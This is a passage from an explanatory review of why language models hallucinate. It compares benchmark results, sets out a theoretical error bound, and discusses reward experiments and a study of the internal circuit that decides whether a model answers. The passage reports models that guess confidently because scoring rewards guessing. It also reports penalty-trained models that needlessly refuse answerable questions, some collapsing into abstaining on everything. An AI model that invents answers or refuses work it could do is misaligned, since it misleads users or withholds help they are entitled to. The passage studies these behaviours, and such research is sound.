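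| Nov 2025, v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31 |
| Early 2026, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 | 40 |
| Apr 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | ~86% | 20 | 37 |
| Apr 2026, v1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ~55% | ~49% | 33 | 22 |
| Aug 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 43 | 22 |
| Sept 2026, v1 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 43 | 19 |
| Sept 2026, v1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 42 | 8 |
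| Oct 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | 2 |
| Oct 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | 5 |
| Dec 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ~57% | 67 | 12 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives about a quarter as many wrong answers as GPT-5 gave at launch. Its accuracy and net score are rounded to whole numbers, so the true number of wrong answers could be anywhere from 11 to 13 per 100 questions. But its hallucination rate is still about 57%, and because of the rounding, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

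The best evidence for the missing-knowledge view comes from Anthropic's models. Wrong answers fell from 31 per 100 questions with Claude 4.1 Opus to 12 with Fable 5.2, although the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 57%. The newer model was, if anything, more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. It made fewer errors because it did not answer correctly on only 21 questions in 100, compared with 64 for the older model.

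The comparison with GPT-5 is less clear-cut because GPT-5 also guessed more often. If its hallucination rate had stayed at 81% while its accuracy rose to 79%, its wrong answers would have fallen from 49 to 17 per 100. By this calculation, better knowledge accounts for 32 points of the 37-point gap in wrong answers between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. If the change in hallucination rate is counted first, better knowledge accounts for about 23 points, still more than half.

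These comparisons span two different sets of questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 1.1 has half as many questions as the launch version, and all of them are private. The company removed saturated and public questions, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that net scores were 2 points lower on average on the new version, with a median difference of 0.6. These differences are very small compared with a rise from 5 to 67.

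Individual models' rates can change more, though. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra's only went from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may partly explain Argon's drop. A model that seldom guesses makes few errors of its own, so answers marked wrong because of a mistake in the reference answer would make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

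Fable's scores may also include some answers from another Claude model, because Anthropic's system can send that model questions that trigger safety filters. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions.

### Models with many gaps that rarely invent

The results for the Gemini 4 models are hard to reconcile with the view that a gap in knowledge forces a model to invent an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4% for Argon. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore fails to answer 52 correctly but gives a wrong answer to only about 2. Fable 5.2 has far fewer gaps in its knowledge but gives about six times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon is more accurate than Argon, at 58%, and its hallucination rate of 11% is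 still low compared with the 50% of both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same questions.

Two models from Google's previous generation allow a closer comparison. On the same version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about 55%. Wrong answers fell from 40 per 100 questions to 22. Knowledge can explain very little of that drop, because accuracy barely changed.

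Results from very small models also suggest that a lack of knowledge does not by itself make models invent answers. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues. It has about a billion parameters and presumably has very little knowledge.

More knowledge does not guarantee fewer errors either. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 per 100 questions, which cancelled the gain in right answers and left the net score unchanged.

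Defenders of the missing-knowledge view can reply that users notice how many wrong answers they get, not the hallucination rate. The number of wrong answers falls as a model learns more, provided that its willingness to guess stays about the same. The Claude models from 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.2 show this pattern. But the condition about guessing matters a good deal, because Argon gives fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.2, both in total and per gap in its knowledge.

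The defenders can make a better argument from the questions that a cautious model leaves unanswered. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra nearly equal net scores on the old questions, but Astra gave 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. On version 1.1, Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon and about 10 more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

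## The view that models guess because guessing is rewarded

On the rewarded-guessing view, models invent answers because training and testing have mostly not penalised wrong answers. The best-known argument for this view is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that pre-training makes some errors unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove them because the tests developers care about reward lucky guesses. In April 2026, *Nature* published the argument with new experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

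### Why pre-training leaves errors

A pre-trained model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Kalai and colleagues use those probabilities to ask whether the model can tell valid statements from false ones. They imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and drawn from the kind of text the model trained on, and half false and picked at random. A simple rule sorts the pile: a statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. The share of the pile that the rule sorts wrongly is the misclassification rate. The team proves that

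error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and V is the number of valid statements. For answers to questions, V is the largest number of valid answers to any one question, and E is the smallest number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the share of real text those statements make up.

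A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so V/E is about 0.005. If the rule sorts 20% of the pile wrongly and δ is 0.02, at least 37% of the model's answers must be false.

The proof considers the two mistakes the rule can make. If the rule passes a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will sometimes produce it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model has given too little probability to something that real text contains. A calibrated model must still give the right total probability to the statements below the cut-off. The valid ones can receive very little of it, so the rest goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the pile.

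This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Pre-training also pushes δ towards zero, because a miscalibrated model could improve its fit to the text just by rescaling its probabilities.

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the misclassification rate for spelling is low, but birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound based on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. The bound builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two unknown people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so by Turing's method the chance that the next birthday belongs to somebody new is about 20%. A model can't have learned that person's birthday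 from the text, so any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

In full, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that are one-off facts. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million. The team's summary, that a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of them appear once, therefore holds only approximately, and for very large training sets.

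The bound explains why models seldom get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. It explains errors in scholarly references less well. Few publications are mentioned only once, yet models freely invent references, as in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

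So far the argument is compatible with the missing-knowledge view, but it applies only to pre-trained models that stay calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move a language model towards that behaviour, and the second half of the argument is about why it often doesn't.

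### When a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining. Guessing a birthday at random, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair, and found that nine give no credit for an abstention. The exception, WildBench, uses a second model to mark replies out of 10. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors would earn 5 or 6.

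A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is q − L(1 − q). This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Solving for L gives the penalty that makes any chosen threshold the right one:

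L = t/(1 − t)

The table applies the rule to a model that has a 60% chance of being right about coke's heating value.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2.)

AA-Omniscience's net score has a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Models are prompted to be cautious but aren't told the penalty. A model that abstains unless it is 90% sure is following the prompt, but it forgoes points on average on questions where its chance of being right is between 50% and 90%. The net score therefore partly measures how close a model's usual threshold for answering is to 50%. OpenAI's published specification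 for its models similarly ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without giving numbers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question of the established benchmarks. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many other benchmarks reward guessing. Some school and university entrance exams already have stated penalties of this kind. If each question states the rule, a single model could in principle do best at every threshold, by guessing when the penalty is low and abstaining when it is high.

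### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, illustrates the problem by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison, listing the newer model as GPT-5-mini. They asked the questions once without mentioning scoring and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

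| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 2025 figures | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, 2025 figures | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −55 |

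o4-mini would rank first in the 2025 comparison if models were ranked by accuracy alone. OpenAI defines the hallucination rate as the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 99% rather than abstaining, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The 2025 figures alone are not enough to show that rewards caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. The rerun is more informative. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini behaved almost exactly like o4-mini, so its earlier abstentions came from caution and not from having learned fewer facts. The caution was also justified. The instruction to guess added about 62 attempts per 100 questions but only about 6 right answers, which implies an accuracy of roughly 9% on the questions GPT-5-mini had declined, compared with 43% on those it had chosen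 to answer.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer helps some of them a good deal, but they still guess too often, which suggests that not knowing the penalty isn't the only reason they guess. Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models of late 2025 with the scoring rule added to each question. When the rule corresponded to a penalty of 1, net scores rose from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, from 7 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but for penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

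The same experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage developers from fixing the problem. The team tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions didn't state a scoring rule, the safeguard raised all four models' net scores but lowered their accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the team had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

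Older models barely reacted to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. A penalty of 100 means a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, no model abstained under any penalty, though between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. Models abstained more often on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100.

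On one ambiguous arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 still guessed after its written reasoning had covered the ambiguity and the 5-point penalty and ended with the conclusion that "I don't know" was the safest reply. Its final answer, 99076.92, was wrong.

### Training with a different reward

A better test of the view is to train the same model under different rewards. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces several replies to each question, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to two small open-weight models from 2024, using general-knowledge questions that people had typed into Google. When a right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0, abstention disappeared. Qwen2.5 7B declined 32.5% of the questions before training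 and none afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 37%, but its rate of wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63%. This is direct evidence that rewarding only right answers can train a model to stop abstaining.

Mohamadi and colleagues changed the reward in the other direction with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. They trained a separate model for each penalty and changed little else. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5 4B on 2,538 hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, with 16 attempts at each problem. The last column uses a penalty of 1 throughout.

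| Penalty in training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 77 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 81 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 77 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by about one in 100. The model trained with that penalty also had the best net score, as the threshold rule predicts. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the team used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report.

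Mohamadi and colleagues checked whether the penalty-1 model abstained on problems it was likely to get wrong. They picked out the 154 problems it declined in at least half of its attempts. The unpenalised model, which almost never abstains, got 33.6% of its attempts at those problems right, compared with 88.5% overall. If the penalised model had abstained at random, the two figures would have been about the same.

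*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar experiments that vary the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty for errors. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers substantially with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### How training can collapse into silence

Penalising wrong answers can also make models too cautious. This happened quickly when Gao and colleagues trained models with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With the smallest of three batch sizes, 64 questions per training step, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

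This happens because this kind of training compares each reply with the average for a group of replies to the same question. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0, and a group contains six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer 0.25 below, and training pushes the model towards abstaining. Early in training, groups with no right answer outnumber those in which a right answer competes with an abstention, so the push towards abstaining dominates before the model has learned to answer more questions. Once every reply in every group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model can learn nothing more from them. Changing the size of the penalty would not remove this bias, because it arises whenever an abstention earns more than a wrong answer.

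KARL, the method the paper is named after, bases the reward on the group of replies. If at least one reply is right, the question counts as one the model can answer, and abstaining loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If no reply is right, abstaining earns a point. In the first stage of training, half of the questions carry the plain right-or-wrong reward, so that the model learns to answer what it can before it learns to decline. When all the questions in that stage carried the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

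The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the general-knowledge questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the model did not train on. The middle rows use fixed rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, listed in that order.

| Reward in training | General: right | General: wrong | General: abstained | Biomedical: right | Biomedical: wrong | Biomedical: abstained |
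|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

On the biomedical questions, KARL cut wrong answers by more than three quarters without reducing the number of right ones. But for Qwen2.5 7B on the general-knowledge questions, the fixed reward with a penalty had a higher net score than KARL (7 against 2), because the model attempted so few of them.

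Most of these experiments do not test specialised recall. Logic puzzles and competition mathematics mainly require reasoning, and a contradiction partway through gives the model a reason to stop. But when a model gives 28.0 for coke's heating value, it has no working to check. KARL trained on general knowledge and used only one specialised test set.

In the experiment closest to specialised recall, Mohamadi and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on medical exam questions with four options each. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 50% to 22%, but it also reduced right answers from 50% to 32%. The model was worse than in mathematics at declining the questions it was likely to get wrong. On the questions that the penalised model mostly declined, the unpenalised model was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% overall and the 25% expected from random guessing.

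### Whether a model can tell what it does not know

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole approach. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, only continues patterns in text and cannot detect internally when it lacks a fact. Rewards might teach it to produce "I don't know" more often, but not to do so at the right times. They conclude that only an outside check can prevent invented answers, and they report perfect precision from a system that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any that fail.

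They are right that abstention is itself a learned pattern of text, but the later results contradict the claim that a model can't apply it selectively. Without a database to consult, the mathematics model declined problems that its unpenalised counterpart mostly got wrong, and GPT-5-mini declined recall questions on which it would rarely have been right. The weaker medical results suggest a more modest objection, that some models have only a faint signal of which questions they would get wrong. An outside check is also limited, because it can confirm only the facts in its database.

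### Whether benchmark scores drive training

Kalai and colleagues state that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data and algorithms, but give no measurements to support this. The training experiments show that rewarding only right answers makes a small model guess. They don't show that the makers of the largest models use such a reward for factual questions. Outsiders can't check whether they do because, as Mohamadi and colleagues note, the reward functions behind leading models are undocumented.

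Benchmarks could influence a model in at least two ways. A developer might train on a benchmark's questions and scoring rule, or release whichever candidate model scores best. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that part of the benefit of fairer scoring depends on benchmarks also being used as training data. Other pressures to guess would remain even with fairer scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also blames reward models, which are programs that score replies during post-training. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident, detailed replies, it teaches the model to guess, however benchmarks are scored.

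Some developers have resisted the pressure. OpenAI released a model that abstained on half of SimpleQA even though it was less accurate than its predecessor, and wrong answers from Google's Gemini models fell sharply between early 2026 and October. Defenders of the view can answer that AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors, had by then become a prominent leaderboard too. The timing fits, but it doesn't show that the leaderboard caused the change. The evidence supports the claim that rewards can create or remove guessing, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. The role of public benchmarks in setting those rewards is still inferred.

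### Whether penalties cause needless refusals

A model penalised for errors may withhold answers it would have got right. The unpenalised model was right on 33.6% of its attempts at the declined problems, which implies that some of this happened. The share grows with the penalty. The penalty-10 model declined 878 of the mathematics problems, and the unpenalised model got 75.2% of those right.

Whether such a refusal is needless depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 10, a model should decline to answer when its confidence is below 91%, and 75% is well below that. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 eliminated about 19 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones per 100 attempts. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much. On the medical questions, the penalty-10 model abstained more than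 99% of the time. This looks like the collapse in KARL but is easier to justify, because none of the medical models reached 91% accuracy even on the questions it answered.

Other refusals are clearly mistakes. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The unpenalised model solved one puzzle on every attempt, but the penalty-10 model declined to answer it 72% of the time, after much the same reasoning.

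To recover lost answers, the team passes each declined problem to a model trained with a lower penalty. On the mathematics problems, a chain that ran from penalty 10 down to penalty 1 got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The penalty-1 model alone got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the chain recovered the lost answers but did hardly better than using a moderate penalty from the start.

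## The view that restraint is trained separately from knowledge

Some researchers think developers set a model's restraint, its tendency to decline or hedge, in post-training, largely independently of how much the model knows. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, call invented answers to unanswerable questions a failure "of control rather than of knowledge". On this view, a model that gives 28.0 for coke's heating value may have some internal signal that it doesn't know the figure, but its training has not linked that signal strongly enough to saying "I don't know".

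The view is compatible with the idea that training rewards guessing, because rewards are one way to set how restrained a model is. If the view is right, models with about the same knowledge should differ widely in how often they invent answers, and a developer should be able to change a model's restraint without changing its knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon knows less than Claude Fable 5.2 but invents answers less often, which is some evidence for the view.

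Developers can train restraint directly through abstention fine-tuning. As *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes it, researchers first check which questions a model can answer correctly, then train it to answer those and decline the rest. The trained model may decline too often or still invent answers.

### Models that know about the same amount

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025. Its software randomly picks a person, business, painting or other entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It then asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. Every model is told to say that it cannot answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough. A small language model picks out the replies that decline. The software compares the rest with the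 subject's Wikipedia description, and counts a reply as a hallucination if it seems to describe something else.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma declined 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. When they described the right subject, both got about 52% of the requested details wrong. Llama may have slightly more knowledge than Gemma, since it would presumably have got some of the declined questions right. But the two differ mainly in how they respond to unfamiliar subjects.

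The published figures allow the same comparison for other models. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of hallucinations among all questions for which the model did not describe the right subject. (Robertson and colleagues divide by attempted questions instead.)

| Model | Right subject | Declined | Hallucinated | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% | 96% |
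| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.4% | 37.9% | 6.8% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.2% | 55.9% | 21.8% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.2% | 38.9% | 13.9% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.1% | 0.4% | 21.5% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.5% | 49.7% | 3.9% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 10.1% | 7.4% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 49.4% | 6.6% | 12% |
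| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.6% | 36.9% | 6.5% | 15% |

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models are the best evidence for this view. The larger one recognised more than twice as many subjects as the smaller one but hallucinated at almost the same rate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) also found that both models hallucinated on 46% of impossible coding requests, such as requests to use software packages that don't exist. According to the paper, the models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

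Other pairs fit less well. Llama 3.1 405B has a much lower rate than the 8-billion-parameter version, and GPT-5 has a much higher one than GPT-5 mini. Rates for OpenAI's models alone range from 7% to 98%, so if training sets restraint, it does so separately for each model, even within one company.

Three of the models declined to answer about half of the questions, which is probably too many. If GPT-5 mini knows about as much as GPT-4.1 mini, it withheld about 32 good descriptions per 100 questions to avoid about 18 bad ones. But human reviewers agreed with the automatic comparison of subjects only 78–79% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

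### Restraint and calibration in August 2026

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* measures restraint on questions that mostly lie beyond a model's knowledge. Its score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ), combines three sub-scores that run from 0 to 1:

- Restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge.
- Avoidance of false answers is 1 minus the share of replies that are wrong and unhedged.
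- Calibration measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on unhedged answers. The researchers sort these answers into ten groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. If a model claimed 90% confidence throughout and was right 40% of the time, it would score 0.5.

EHQ = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

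The researchers chose the weights before seeing the results, because they judged that a false answer stated as fact does the most harm. The table shows nine of the 14 models. The last column is the share of questions answered correctly and without hedging, which equals avoidance minus restraint.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance | Calibration | EHQ | Right, unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 10.3% |
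| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 2.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 5.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 10.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 7.2% |

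Claude models took the top four places. Two of them are from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and one of those dates from 2024. The Haiku models gave the fewest right answers of all 14 models but also the fewest wrong ones, about 11 per 100 questions. Claude 5 Sonnet gave about as many right answers as GPT-5.4-mini, but it gave 16 wrong ones per 100 questions and GPT-5.4-mini gave 63. Differences in knowledge explain little of that gap, unless Sonnet declined many questions it could have answered correctly.

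The researchers present Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini as opposite trade-offs between restraint and calibration. Haiku declines or hedges more than any other model, with middling calibration. GPT-5.4-mini answers nearly everything, but its stated confidence is a better guide to which answers to check. The two models differ enormously in restraint but only slightly in calibration. GPT-5.4-mini's stated confidence is off by 37 percentage points on average, against 42 for Haiku, and it ranks second only because most of the panel is poorly calibrated. Gemma 4 31B is a clearer example of more restraint without better calibration, with twice the restraint of GPT-5.4-mini and the worst calibration of all. Across the 14 models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.67.

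Newer models scored higher than their predecessors in all four pairs that the researchers could compare, by an average of 0.052. This is weak evidence of a trend, because if age made no difference, all four scores would still change in the same direction one time in eight. The gains came largely from calibration. GPT-5.4-mini improved on GPT-4o mini by 0.093, the most of any pair, with almost no change in restraint. Claude 5 Sonnet was less restrained than Claude 4 Sonnet and gave more wrong answers. Only Llama 4 Maverick was clearly more restrained than its predecessor, Llama 3 70B. Differences between model families were much larger than any of these changes, as expected if each developer trains its models differently.

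The test has weaknesses that matter for this view in particular. It rewards declining to answer, so a model that declined almost every question and matched Claude 4.5 Haiku's calibration on the few it answered would score about 0.90, higher than any model tested. The grading program's bias towards the Claude models also inflates their lead, though it could explain only about a quarter of the 46-point gap in restraint between Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers left out models that reason before answering, including recent Gemini models whose reasoning they could not switch off, so the ranking may not hold for such models. Restraint may also not be a single quality, since Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on questions about invented people and places but eleventh on documents with a missing value.

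### The parts of a model that tip it towards answering

Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it has a signal of its own ignorance that its answers don't reflect, because comparisons between finished models can't show this.

Before a model begins its reply, it gives every possible first word a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 words that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and subtracted the highest score among them from the highest score among all other words. A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

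The team measured this margin in ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had answers, while others concerned things that nobody knows or came with passages that lacked the necessary information. In a pair with one question of each kind, the unanswerable one would have the lower margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore had some signal that an answer was missing, but the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

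The team looked for the source of the margin in the model's layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a unit that processes the result. Every head and unit adds its output to a running total, which determines the final scores. The margin is therefore roughly a sum of small contributions towards answering or abstaining.

The team then attached a dial to each head and unit that could turn its output down. The search had three steps:

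1. They adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they added pressure to turn every dial up. The parts whose dials stayed down anyway are the ones they call abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the same settings, they added pressure to turn every dial down. The parts whose dials stayed up are the ones they call commitment-promoting.

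Most dials followed the pressure. The exceptions, typically about 5% of a model's parts, make up what the team calls the commit-abstain circuit. The parts that promote commitment tend to be in earlier layers. Even when a model abstains, the running total favours answering through about the first 80% of the layers and only then shifts towards abstaining. When a model answers when it should abstain, this late shift is too weak.

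Boosting the parts changed the models' behaviour in the expected direction, but each intervention reduced one kind of error and increased the other. With the commitment-promoting parts boosted up to threefold, needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 21.0% of answerable questions, while answers to unanswerable questions rose from 29.6% to 41.8%. Boosting the abstention-promoting parts cut answers to unanswerable questions to 19.7% and raised needless abstentions to 41.5%.

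Removing the commitment-promoting parts made the models answer more often, although it should have made them more cautious. Switches from abstaining to answering outnumbered the reverse by 31.7% to 3.4%, and the margin became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The labels partly explain this. The search sorts parts by how differently they act on the two kinds of question, not by whether they promote answering or abstaining overall, so a "commitment-promoting" part may also hold a model back when a question has no answer.

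The team trained a small classifier on the circuit's separate contributions instead of their sum. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. This is the strongest evidence that the models had information about which questions were answerable that they did not fully use.

These experiments show that a few parts of a model strongly affect whether it answers. They don't show that post-training produced those parts, because the team examined only finished models. They also don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the coke question, whose wording gives no sign that a model lacks the number.

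### A direction for abstention

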